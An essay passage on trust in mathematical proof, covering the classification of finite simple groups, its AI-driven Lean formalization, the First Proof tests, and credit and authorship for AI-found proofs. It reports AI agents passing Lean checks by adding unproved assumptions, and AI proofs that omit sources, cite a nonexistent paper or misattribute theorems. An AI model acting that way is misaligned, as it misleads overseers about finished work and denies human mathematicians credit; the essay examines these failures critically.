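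One of the six, Carsten Thomassen, still wants a proof without a computer. Such a proof would have to use a different idea, because in the 1960s Edward Moore constructed a map in which the smallest reducible configuration has a ring of 12 countries. Any proof of Heesch's kind must therefore deal with at least one ring of that size, which has 22,144 colourings.

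## The classification of finite simple groups: a human proof too long for one person

About a hundred mathematicians worked out the classification of the finite simple groups on paper, with only occasional help from machines. The proof fills some 15,000 pages, and probably no one has read them all. Critics can't blame the computer for this, as they could with the four colour proof. If a proof gives knowledge only when some person can follow it from beginning to end, this one has never given any, yet mathematicians have relied on the result for forty years.

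### What the theorem lists

A cube has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same, because any of its six faces can end up on top in any of four positions. These rotations form a group whose operation is doing one rotation after another.

Many groups can be broken down into smaller ones. For example, the 24 rotations of a cube rearrange the three axes through the centres of opposite faces in six possible ways. Four of the rotations leave every axis in place: a half-turn about each axis, and the rotation that does nothing. The group of 24 can therefore be broken down into this group of four, called a normal subgroup, and a group of six rearrangements. Both can be broken down further, and the process ends with groups of 2, 2, 2 and 3 elements. A group that cannot be broken down in this way is simple. The 60 rotations of a dodecahedron form a simple group, even though 60 has many factors.

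The theorem states that every finite simple group is one of the following:

- a group with a prime number of elements, such as the rotations of a regular pentagon in the plane;
- an alternating group, which consists of the rearrangements of five or more objects that take an even number of swaps;
- a group of Lie type, from one of sixteen infinite families built over finite number systems, mostly out of matrices;
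- one of 26 sporadic groups, which fit into no family. The largest, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

This is useful because a question about all finite groups often comes down to checking the groups on the list.

The proof, like Kempe's, assumes that a counterexample exists and takes the smallest one, which here is a simple group missing from the list. Any simple group inside it is smaller and therefore on the list. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved, in 255 pages, that a finite simple group has an even number of elements unless that number is an odd prime. A group with an even number of elements contains an involution, an element that does nothing when applied twice, like a half-turn. The elements that can be applied before or after the involution with the same result form a smaller group, called its centralizer. Group theorists worked out what the centralizer could look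 like and then what the whole group had to be. Sometimes this led to a previously unknown group, as in 1965, when Zvonimir Janko found the first new sporadic group for nearly a century.

### An announcement and a missing case

In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein set out a 16-step plan for the classification, and group theorists divided the cases among themselves. He announced in 1983 that they had finished. Journals had refereed the separate papers, but no referee had seen the whole proof. *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker's history of the project, treats trust and consensus as part of how it worked. The proof's length is uncertain. Scientific American gives 15,000 pages and mentions people who say 10,000, while the University of Warwick's *Classification of Finite Simple Groups* gives around 20,000.

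The proof was missing one case, the quasithin groups, which roughly resemble groups of small matrices over a number system whose size is a power of two. Geoffrey Mason had written about 800 pages on them but never finished or published the manuscript, as experts gradually learned. Michael Aschbacher, who had done as much as anyone to complete the proof, later admitted that in the early 1990s he often called the classification a theorem while knowing that, formally, it was not one. He and Stephen Smith spent seven years on the quasithin groups and published their 1,221-page proof in 2004. Four years later, Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon filled a smaller gap, a case that earlier authors had left out because of a calculation error.

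Kempe's readers missed a mistake in a complete argument. Most people who cited the classification in 1983 had no complete argument to check, and relied on Gorenstein's judgement that one existed. The theorem was true, but the proof was still incomplete. It is reasonable to object when an AI company announces a result before outsiders can examine it, but human mathematicians have not always met that standard either.

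### Experts who would not be replaced

The papers are hard to use without the people who wrote them, partly because published mathematics contains errors that only specialists know about. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, says that mathematicians rarely correct mistakes in public, so the corrections survive only as folklore. He had AI check a few dozen papers in his own areas. It flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real. A proof of 15,000 pages must have a lot of folklore. Once everyone who knows it has died, a reader who finds a false lemma will have no one to ask whether the error matters.

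Gorenstein's announcement probably made this worse. A young mathematician had little reason to enter a field whose leader had declared the main problem solved, much as students stayed away from foliations after Thurston. In 2011 Aschbacher, Smith, Solomon and Richard Lyons, all by then in their sixties, published a 350-page overview of the proof.

Gorenstein had already started on a more thorough remedy, a second-generation proof written with Lyons and Solomon as one continuous argument in a uniform style. It should run to about 7,000 pages. It can be shorter than the first proof because the full list of finite simple groups is now known. The first proof had to allow for sporadic groups that nobody had discovered yet, and different authors often covered the same ground. The first volume came out in 1994, two years after Gorenstein's death, and the tenth in 2023. Only a few mathematicians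 are doing this work, though some younger ones have joined, including Inna Capdeboscq at Warwick.

### Whether a group can know what no member knows

Mathematicians say they know the classification. They also say that knowing a theorem requires a proof that somebody has worked through, and nobody has worked through all of this one. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell (2023) address this puzzle in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, drawing on a study by the historian Alma Steingart. They argue that any account of how the theorem counts as knowledge must include the community that proved it.

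Alternatively, each mathematician might know the theorem on the word of others, as Burge held for the four colour theorem. Trust in that theorem rested on a few people who had together checked the whole proof within months. For the classification, it rests on a different person for each part, and until 2004 nobody could vouch for the part on quasithin groups.

John Hardwig described the choice in 1985, using a physics paper with 99 authors. Either a person can know something when other people hold most of the evidence, or it is the team that knows it. The first answer is more plausible than it may seem. A reader of the 350-page overview can learn what each main paper proves, see that together they cover every case, and take the individual results on trust. In Secco and Pereira's terms, she surveys the proof globally, while other people have checked it locally. She then seems to know the theorem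 herself. But her knowledge is only as reliable as the work of people she has never met, so Habgood-Coote and Tanswell are right that the community can't be left out. The further claim that the community itself knows something beyond what its members know seems unnecessary here.

The years from 1983 to 2004 are a harder test. Some philosophers hold that a group believes whatever its members jointly accept. By that standard, group theorists believed the classification, and it was true, but they did not know it by proof because part of the proof did not exist. A single author can also leave out a case, but a group can do so because every member assumes somebody else has dealt with it.

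Alexander Bird argued in 2010 that science can know a result that everyone alive has forgotten, as long as it is in a journal where someone could find it and use it. His argument fits a short paper better than it fits the classification. Libraries will keep all 500 or so articles, but if nobody left can put them together, it is doubtful that anyone could still use them.

Like a long machine proof, the whole classification is too much for anyone to take in. But somebody once understood each of its pages and could have answered a question about it, and a few people also understood the plan. An AI proof may have nobody who understands either its pages or its plan, and people should object to that rather than to its length.

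### Dozens of agents and 24 days

Georges Gonthier and his colleagues took six years to formalize Feit and Thompson's theorem alone, finishing in 2012. In a Lean discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), one contributor thought it hopeless to ask people to formalize the whole classification and suggested making it a standard challenge for AI. On October 26, 2026, the company Axiom Math released a complete formal proof of the classification. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the agents produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

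The fullest account of the work is *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Axiom's staff divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, which the agents claimed one by one. Early on, some agents finished tasks by adding an assumption that nobody had proved. Lean accepted the results because "if A, then B" can be a valid theorem even when A is unproved. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that rested on such assumptions. Something similar happened with the quasithin groups, where people also built on a part that someone else was going to supply. The group theorists took about a decade to notice the problem, while Axiom's staff noticed theirs within weeks.

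Translating the papers into Lean exposed many errors. Most were misprints, mistakes in tables or forgotten conditions, but Axiom counts 34 departures from the published record that were more serious. One was in Aschbacher and Smith's own work on quasithin groups, where a lemma equates two quantities. The agents found a group for which one of the quantities is 1 when it should be 2. Replacing the equation with an inequality made the lemma true, but a later argument relied on the equation. Axiom therefore had to extend an earlier part of the proof to cover the cases that the inequality left open.

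Other problems were inconsistencies between sources. *FormaTheoria* (2026), an earlier, partial formalization, records that different authors' definitions of the Suzuki 2-groups conflict. Each paper can be correct under its own definition, so a referee who sees only one of them has nothing to object to.

The worst error was in John Walter's 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which classifies the unbalanced groups. The proof that the list of finite simple groups is complete depends on this theorem. Every finite group G has a largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements, written O(G). G is unbalanced if it contains an involution with centralizer C such that O(C) is not contained in O(G) (Cook, 2026, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*).

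Walter relied on the claim that if a group is in a certain family, so is the simple group inside the centralizer of an involution acting on it. The agents found that this fails for PSL₂(49). Its elements are two-by-two matrices with determinant 1 over a number system with 49 elements, where a matrix and its negative count as the same. Raising every entry to the seventh power is a symmetry of this group. Doing it twice changes nothing, because x⁴⁹ = x for every x in the system, so the symmetry is an involution. The seventh power leaves exactly seven of the 49 numbers unchanged, and the matrices made from those seven form the simple group PSL₂(7), which Walter's family excludes.

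The theorem is true, but Axiom needed another proof. Its staff consulted Lyons and Solomon, and a theory Solomon had developed in 1976 suggested an approach. The agents then completed the proof by proving a new result in group theory, called "Preservation of simple tops". After the project ended, Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter proof that uses the original methods and does not need the new result.

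Aschbacher once wrote that the proof was certain to contain errors, but that the chance of any particular one being hard to repair was practically zero. Axiom's work is the best test of this so far, and it mostly supports him, since the classification survived all 34 problems. However, Walter's error was not easy to repair, at least for the agents. They found the counterexample, but two of the few people who knew the subject firsthand supplied the idea for getting around it. In twenty years, nobody of that generation may be left to consult.

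*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 people and no AI system as contributors to the formal proof. Lyons and Solomon are not among the 31. The mathematicians who first proved the classification are represented by their work in a corpus of 715 papers and books.

### What the formal proof gives a reader

Lean's kernel has checked every step, so people no longer need to remember which lemmas are sound. It is less certain that the formal statement is the right one. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard notes that the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. Most of these definitions are in the Tau Ceti library rather than mathlib. AI systems write all of Tau Ceti's code, and people direct and review the plans. By mid-November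 Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic definitions carefully. A few patient experts could do it, since 5,600 lines is only about a hundred pages.

Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the formal statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. If the definition of the Monster described some other group, the real Monster would be a finite simple group missing from the list, so the statement would be false and could have no valid proof. This is a good argument that the list leaves nothing out, but it does not show that the list includes nothing extra. If a faulty definition of some family covered extra groups, the statement that every finite simple group is on the list would still be true, and easier to prove.

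The Lean code gives some practical help to a student who wants to learn the proof. She can look up which results a theorem depends on, and check whether a lemma is correct before she spends a month on it. If she can't see why a supposedly obvious step is true, she can find the missing details there. But she can't learn the subject by reading the code. At 50 lines to a page it would fill about 860,000 pages, nearly 60 times as many as the original. It also follows the first-generation proof, which mathematicians wrote before they knew what the answer would be. And she can't find out from it why the quasithin groups need separate treatment, or which of the 380 tasks contained a new idea and which were routine.

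The second-generation proof was meant to make sure that the theorem is right and to let later mathematicians see why. Axiom has accomplished most of the first goal. To see why the theorem is right, a student still needs the 350-page overview and the volumes that Gorenstein, Lyons and Solomon began.

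## First Proof: earlier work that AI proofs leave uncited

Axiom's agents formalized the classification from a known collection of 715 papers and books, so anyone can see whose work they used. A language model that proves a theorem by itself provides no such list. Its proof can be correct but never mention an idea it depends on, even one that took somebody years to find. Much of the evidence of such omissions comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems they have solved but not yet published.

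### Ten questions in February 2026

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) set ten questions from their own research, most of them lemmas from larger works. Each had a human proof of about five pages or less that had never appeared online. The team posted encrypted answers, invited anyone to try the questions for about a week, and asked participants for complete transcripts of their exchanges with AI. It did not grade the responses or check how much people had helped the AI.

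The team also tried the questions on two public models, Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. The table describes each question roughly and gives the setter's opinion of the best answer.

| Setter | What the question asked | Best answer in the team's own tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Martin Hairer | Whether a random field from quantum theory keeps the same events of probability zero after a smooth shift | Cited a rough sketch on Hairer's homepage as a detailed proof |
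| 2. Paul Nelson | Whether a single function makes a certain integral nonzero for a whole class of representations | Found a suitable function but failed at the key step |
| 3. Lauren Williams | For a random process that settles into a given distribution, without using the distribution's formula to define it | Used the formula |
| 4. Nikhil Srivastava | Whether an inequality holds for a certain way of combining two polynomials | Followed a plan that cannot work |
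| 5. Andrew Blumberg | For a test of connectivity in the topology of objects with symmetries | Gave the right statement but sketched or garbled parts of the proof |
| 6. Daniel Spielman | Whether every network has a large set of points with few links among them, in a precise sense | Gave no proof |
| 7. Shmuel Weinberger | Whether a certain kind of group with an element of order two can be the fundamental group of a special closed manifold | Relied on a false lemma |
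| 8. Mohammed Abouzaid | Whether a surface made of flat pieces in four dimensions, four at each corner, always has a certain kind of smoothing | Handled the corners but made a mistake in joining them up |
| 9. Joe Kileel | For equations that detect whether the scale factors on a family of number arrays split into simple products | Essentially correct |
| 10. Tamara Kolda | For a fast way to solve a large system of equations that comes from data with missing entries | Correct, and faster than Kolda's own method |

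AI companies did better with unreleased systems. OpenAI judged five of its ten proofs likely to be correct and withdrew its earlier confidence in a sixth (*Our First Proof submissions*, February 20, 2026). Google's system seemed to solve six problems, though experts disagreed about one. Howlett's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (2026) reports that the two companies together solved as many as eight at least partly. Google said nobody had intervened. OpenAI's staff had suggested retrying particular strategies, asked for clearer proofs after hearing from experts, and sometimes chose the best of several attempts, so its score doesn't show what the model could do alone.

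Both questions that the public models solved had close precedents. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that a nearly identical proof of the ninth already existed. Kolda thought the answer to the tenth contained an insight that was obvious in hindsight but she had missed. She then searched a few keywords and found the main idea in an earlier paper that the model had not cited. She plans to borrow from the model's solution and hopes "to do a better job at attribution of the ideas".

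### Four systems and thirty referees

For the second round, reported in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran all four systems themselves between May 28 and June 1. Each system had 24 hours to answer ten new problems without human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and check its work: ProofCouncil, from ETH Zürich and Aarhus University; the UCLA Moonshot Harness, whose developers include Terence Tao; and Princeton's Momus.

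Thirty expert referees graded the solutions, with two or three reading each one. The solutions carried animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, to hide which system had written them from the referees. The editors, who did know, then rated each solution essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. The first two ratings counted as a pass. Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. A technical fault left ProofCouncil without an answer to one problem. The results came out on June 10, 2026.

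Referees could not rate a correct and comprehensible solution below "minor revisions", however bad its citations were. The seven out of ten is therefore a score for correctness, and a solution could pass even if a journal would have rejected it for leaving out its sources. Referees flagged missing or wrong citations in at least 23 of the 39 solutions, including at least 11 of the 17 that passed.

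### Schwartz's argument without his name

Giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends makes a Möbius band, but only if the strip is long enough. In 1977 Benjamin Halpern and Charles Weaver conjectured that its length must be more than √3 times its width. Richard Schwartz, of Brown University, worked on this on and off for about four years and published a proof in 2025. For First Proof he set a variant in which a strip made of triangles shrinks along some edges and stretches along others. His theorem does not cover such strips, so an AI system had to find its own proof or adapt his. Schwartz expected a good graduate student who knew his proof to solve the variant fairly quickly, but thought someone who didn't know it might need years.

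ProofCouncil, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT all solved the problem by adapting Schwartz's argument. ProofCouncil's solution followed his paper line by line in places, even using his terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and his labels B, T, D and H, but did not cite it. The UCLA solution cited two older works on the subject but not his paper. ChatGPT's solution cited him only as background for the other half of the proof. One referee called the omission from UCLA's bibliography "pretty shocking".

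The missing citation also misleads readers about what the systems achieved. Someone who had never heard of Schwartz's paper would think that a machine had done years of work in a day. The citation would show them that the solution is a competent adaptation of the kind he expected from a good student. This difference matters to anyone predicting how these systems will perform on a problem without such a precedent.

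Referees could not always tell whether a system had used earlier work. Two solutions to the first problem, which is about logic, resembled arguments by the logician Dan Turetsky but did not cite them. A referee thought it reasonably likely that the systems had drawn on his work, partly because the title of one of his papers shares words with the problem.

Some of the work was new. For example, ProofCouncil's proof about a heat equation with random noise took a different route from the human proof and established a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated it essentially flawless. On another problem, ProofCouncil would have done better with a more thorough search for sources. It reduced a question about weighted coin tosses to a criterion, but did not identify that criterion as a case of a known conjecture. With that connection, it could have used a published theorem by Alexey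 Pokrovskiy to settle the question for all very small probabilities.

### Easy steps at length, hard steps in a sentence

The referees repeatedly complained that solutions explained routine steps in great detail and rushed the difficult ones. Tao has noticed the same pattern in AI-written proofs. UCLA's solution to the ninth problem even justifies a step with "because (d-1)-b=d-b-1". ChatGPT's solution to the eighth problem covers easy material at length, then gives the crucial step one vague paragraph that appeals to standard arguments and cites important works unrelated to the claim.

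A citation lets an author skip a step because someone else has already proved it, so a false citation can hide a gap. ChatGPT's solution to the fourth problem quoted a theorem that it attributed to a paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The theorem was essentially what Guth had asked solvers to prove, and his paper does not contain it. In a subtler case, involving the heat equation, ChatGPT cited a real result that holds "almost everywhere" as if it held everywhere. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a non-expert would have trouble finding that error.

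*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes a program that extracts each citation from a proof and searches for it on the preprint server arXiv. The program accepts a citation if an author's surname, or at least half the words of the title, matches one of the top three results. This check would expose many made-up papers, but not the theorem falsely credited to Guth, because the cited paper exists. It also cannot detect missing citations.

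### How a model can use an idea and lose its source

Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, using software that adjusts the model's numerical settings to reduce its errors. A technique that appears in many proofs will affect those settings because it helps with prediction, but the settings don't store a reference with each technique. The model has to learn separately who invented the technique, from the fewer passages that say so, and it may learn one without the other. It also writes a bibliography by producing likely text, so a reference may look plausible even though the paper doesn't exist. In February, one answer to Blumberg's question attributed the result to a nonexistent paper.

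Forgetting of this kind probably does not explain every omission in June. First Proof let the systems fetch papers while they worked, so Schwartz's terms and labels could have come from a copy of his paper as easily as from training. In that case, the system had access to the source but did not cite it, even though the prompt for ChatGPT, for example, asked for "careful citations".

Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* quotes Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, on the missing citations: "If it was a human, one might call it plagiarism." Plagiarists pass off someone else's work as their own, and either know it or should have checked. A mathematician who reproduced Schwartz's labels would almost certainly know where they came from. It's much less clear that a model knows this in any comparable sense, and a model has no career to advance by hiding the source.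 People also forget where they learned a trick, but a colleague can remind them, and they can apologize and cite the source next time.

Schwartz loses the same credit even if nobody meant to take it. It therefore makes sense to hold the people who publish a proof responsible for tracing its sources, as the Leiden Declaration on AI in mathematics does, and to expect companies to train models that cite better.

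### The Erdős announcement of October 2025

The reverse mistake is to find an existing proof and announce it as new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems of Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing them, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers, and Weil deleted the post. Finding those papers was useful and gave their authors credit that the list had not, but the announcement would have given that credit to GPT-5.

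Most cases are harder to classify than this one. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom adopt Tao's idea of a range from reproducing a known solution to recombining known techniques in ways that can count as real research. The solutions to Schwartz's problem are somewhere in the middle. In August 2026 Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open Erdős problems as a test for AI. They say their controls fix several weaknesses of company announcements, such as unreported failures and hidden costs, but cannot rule out that part of an answer was already in the literature.

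First Proof reduces this risk by using unpublished problems, and it has used AI to find earlier work that the setters missed. While preparing the June round, the team dropped one candidate problem because a model immediately reduced it to a known result. Another problem's author withdrew it after an AI search found a reference from which the answer quickly followed.

AI citations have improved since June. First Proof (2026) published the results of a third round on October 14, in which ProofCouncil solved nine of ten problems and OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Referees judged the citations adequate in four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. ProofCouncil uses Astra as its base model, so much of the problem seems to be how thoroughly a system searches for sources, and more searching can reduce it. But the ProofCouncil run cost $1,888, compared with $36 for Astra's,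 and the extra money also paid for better proofs. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the June and October scores into one success rate, because both the problems and the marking changed.

### Credit that reaches back one step

Even perfect citations might not preserve credit for human work. David Bachman, a professor of mathematics, makes this argument as profbachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, an essay from June 2026:

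1. A paper cites the results it uses directly, but not usually the results that those results depend on.
2. If a machine proof uses a human theorem, it should cite that theorem. A later proof that uses only the machine's result will cite the machine's result.
3. Machine proofs will probably multiply faster than human ones.
4. More and more proofs will therefore depend on human work that they do not cite, even if every author follows the rules.

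OpenAI's release in October made the third step look more likely. Leech and colleagues report that its 372 results took an average of about three hours each of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, and very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

Human mathematicians have always left some earlier work uncited too. Few people who use Cantor's diagonal argument cite his paper, and his reputation has hardly suffered. But when people cite one mathematician's theorem in place of another's, the credit goes to someone who can use it to get a job. The change also usually happens slowly. If AI systems build several layers of results on a young mathematician's lemma within a month, people could stop citing her work before anyone considers her for a permanent post.

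Bachman suggests that losing such credit may be acceptable in return for faster progress, since mathematics belongs to humanity as a whole. He wants mathematicians to develop new ways of recognizing human contributions. This loss may be more avoidable than he thinks, because ProofCouncil's October run improved on Astra's in both correctness and citation. Credit also helps to produce the ideas that machines use. As Bachman says, a mathematician may spend years on one theorem for a single line on a CV and the opportunities it brings. If those opportunities disappear, fewer people will do work like the four years of research on paper strips.

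Computers could also trace credit further back than bibliographies do. A formal proof records every theorem it uses, so a program can follow the chain down to the axioms. If proof libraries recorded who first proved each theorem, the program could list everyone whose results a proof depends on. It would still miss some of the people who matter most. The solutions to Schwartz's problem, for example, reuse his argument but prove everything again for a different kind of strip, so his theorem would not appear in the chain.

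## The unit distance problem: who is named as author

The problems in First Proof already had human solutions, so a mathematician like Schwartz could recognize his own argument in a machine's answer. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI published a new proof, which refutes a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. An unreleased model found the proof, and the paper lists "OpenAI" as its only author. Mathematicians still disagree about who should be named.

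### From a knight's move to number fields

Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 such pairs. A unit square grid gives about 2n, because most points have four nearest neighbours and counting neighbours for every point counts each pair twice.

A grid can give more pairs if we choose a longer distance. A chess knight moves a distance of √5 squares in any of eight directions. If we shrink the board until the knight's move has length 1, every point away from the edge is at distance 1 from eight others, so n points form about 4n such pairs. A distance of √65 has 16 directions, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and √1105 has 32.

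The numbers 5, 65 and 1105 factor into primes as 5, 5 × 13 and 5 × 13 × 17. Write the point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi, where i² = −1. Each of these primes then splits into two mirror-image factors, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying together one factor of each prime gives a point at the right distance from the origin. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i both lie √65 from the origin. Each further prime doubles the number of choices but also lengthens the distance, which has to fit inside the grid. A grid of n points has room for only about log n / log log n primes, so Erdős got n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, for some constant C. The exponent approaches 1 as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3).

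The model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. A number field is a system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, and its degree is how many fractions it takes to write down one of its members. The numbers a + bi, with a and b fractions, have degree 2. The proof in OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* uses an endless sequence of fields of degree 2f, where f grows without limit. In outline:

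1. Each of t chosen primes splits into f mirror-image pairs of factors instead of one pair. There are 2^(tf) ways to pick one factor from every pair.
2. These factors are ideals, which multiply like numbers but are not always numbers themselves. The picks fall into h classes, so some class contains at least 2^(tf)/h of them. Dividing one pick by another from the same class gives a true number. Dividing that number by its mirror image gives a number of absolute value 1, which is a step of length 1.
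3. In the chosen fields h is at most H^f, for a fixed H smaller than 2^t. The number of unit steps therefore grows exponentially with f.
4. Every number in the field has f versions, each a point in its own plane, and the unit steps have length 1 in all of them. The model took a regular array of points with these f coordinates, kept the ones inside a bounded region, and then used only the first coordinate. No two points coincide there, and the unit steps keep their length.
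5. The number of points, n, also grows at most exponentially with f. The average point therefore has at least a fixed power of n unit neighbours, and there are at least n^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ above zero.

Number theorists already knew how to build such fields, from work that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich published in 1964 and others later extended. The model's new step was to apply them to points in the plane. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the proof, with an exponent that exceeds 1 by about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote it, soon raised the exponent to about 1.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026).

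Sawin also explains why people had missed the idea. Replacing the numbers a + bi with any other fixed field gives the same bound that Erdős found, so nothing suggested that the choice of field mattered. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He thought of letting the degree grow, but he found the prospect frightening and knew that this approach often fails. Most people working on the problem were trying to prove the conjecture.

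### What OpenAI released

OpenAI states in the paper that the solution was completely automated. An AI wrote the prompt, which asked for either a proof or a disproof and specified that partial progress would not count. People at the company started reading the answer only after an AI grading system had reported high confidence in it. They edited the proof for publication, adding references and putting it in a clearer order, and sent a draft to outside experts. The paper reproduces the prompt and the model's first answer in full, so readers can compare the raw proof with the edited one.

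The paper does not name the model. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) described it as a general-purpose reasoning model that the company was testing on a collection of Erdős problems. OpenAI also released an abridged version of the model's chain of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it answers. Outsiders cannot rerun an unreleased model, so they have to take the company's word that nobody steered it. Some readers did not believe this, and one commenter on a computer science blog was certain that OpenAI had adjusted the system after failed attempts.

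The nine mathematicians checked the proof, shortened it and traced its ideas to earlier work, some of which OpenAI's paper had not cited. Their separate reflections differ on how much the model achieved. In Alon and colleagues' paper, Timothy Gowers writes that he would have recommended the result to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation. Arul Shankar thought it showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Melanie Matchett Wood was less enthusiastic. She believes the same experts would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent reading the model's, though she accepts that nobody had a reason to bring those experts together.

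Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints from which experts could reconstruct it. He guesses that the list for the unit distance proof would be fairly short. It might start with "look for a counterexample", then suggest generalizing Erdős's grid, and then suggest using fields of increasing degree with primes of bounded size. A short list counts against calling the proof deep, but it doesn't weaken the model's claim to have found it. Anyone who gave a colleague those hints would expect to be a co-author, and the prompt contained none of them, not even whether the conjecture was true.

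Mathematicians who cite the result already describe its origin differently. Alon and colleagues credit "an internal model at OpenAI". Sawin, who co-wrote that paper, credits "a team at OpenAI" in his own paper. Senger (2026) writes in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* that artificial intelligence disproved the conjecture.

### A company as author

Bill Gasarch and Lance Fortnow write the blog Computational Complexity. Four days after the announcement, Gasarch pointed out in *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026) that the paper had no human authors. He named three OpenAI researchers who had worked on the result: Lijie Chen, who had used the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, who had checked the proof. When a reader complained about the author line, Gasarch replied that perhaps these three should have been the authors.

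Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected in the comments. He wrote that the proof was an achievement of the whole company, because so much goes into creating a model that can find it, and that "singling out humans at the end of the funnel is simply inappropriate". Gasarch deferred to him.

Bubeck is right that typing a prompt, or passing one along, was a tiny part of the work. But if many people deserve credit, the natural response is to list them all, and OpenAI named no one. Fortnow, who agreed with Bubeck about this paper, compares it in *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) to the paper that confirmed the Higgs boson, which has only "ATLAS Collaboration" under its title but lists nearly three thousand names at the end. Fortnow thinks that OpenAI should do the same if it publishes the proof formally, and appoint at least one person to handle correspondence and legal questions.

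Physicists had to work out what such a name stands for. In *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, published on Silicon Reckoner, the mathematician Michael Harris recounts some of their rules, drawing on a study by the historian Peter Galison. In 1988 the team behind a detector at Stanford decided to list all its physicists as authors of every physics paper and its engineers as authors of the first one. In 1994 a team at Fermilab required twelve hours of work a week for authorship. Any such threshold is a little arbitrary, but it lets readers know what a person did to be listed. OpenAI has published no rule of this kind.

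It's also doubtful that building a model makes someone an author. The programmers who wrote Lean are not authors of the theorems it checks. Fortnow himself thinks that OpenAI's claim to authorship would end once it released the model, because the model would then be a tool. In his view, an outsider who used it to solve a problem, even with a single prompt, would be the author and should disclose the model's role.

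This rule makes more sense as a rule about who can answer questions. While a model is private, only the company can say how it was used or run it again, but after release, the person with the prompt can do both. The rule can't be about contribution, because releasing the model doesn't change what the engineers contributed.

Isabel Dahlgren's essay *The Leiden Declaration* uses another Erdős problem, number 1196, to show an awkward result of Fortnow's rule. GPT-5.4 Pro solved the problem when prompted by Liam Price, and various experts then verified the solution. Under Fortnow's rule Price would be the sole author, even though his prompt did not supply the proof and other people established that the proof was correct. Marco Trombetti of the University of Naples points out in *ProofForum* (2026) that the person behind an AI proof may have chosen the problem, designed hundreds of prompts, guided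 the search and selected the final argument. Someone who did all of that has a fair claim to be an author. For the unit distance problem, however, one AI wrote the prompt and another picked out the answer, so hardly any of these jobs were left for a person.

### Other author lines

OpenAI defended its practice in August 2026, when it released the ten results by its Astra model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* argues that claiming human authorship for a proof that an AI generated entirely would misrepresent both the system's contribution and real human intellectual work.

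OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of the papers and credits the model with the ideas. This is clearer than the author line in May, which left readers to guess whether "OpenAI" meant the finder or the publisher. Harris quotes one of the people who wrote the Leiden Declaration on AI in mathematics, who found it clever and "extremely political" to take all the responsibility and no credit. The complaint is reasonable with regard to publicity, since OpenAI sells the model that gets the credit. But critics had asked AI companies to accept responsibility, and it's hard to fault OpenAI for doing so. A company's promise is still less useful to readers than a named mathematician who knows the proof and will answer questions about it.

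Soon after OpenAI's paper appeared, Anthropic announced its own disproof, with a weaker bound than Sawin's, and put its model's name on the author line. A reader of Fortnow's post remarked that there was now "Claude" as an author. Naming the model tells readers more directly where the ideas came from. But Claude is a family of models, so the name alone doesn't identify which one was used, and nobody can write to Claude in five years to ask about a gap in a lemma.

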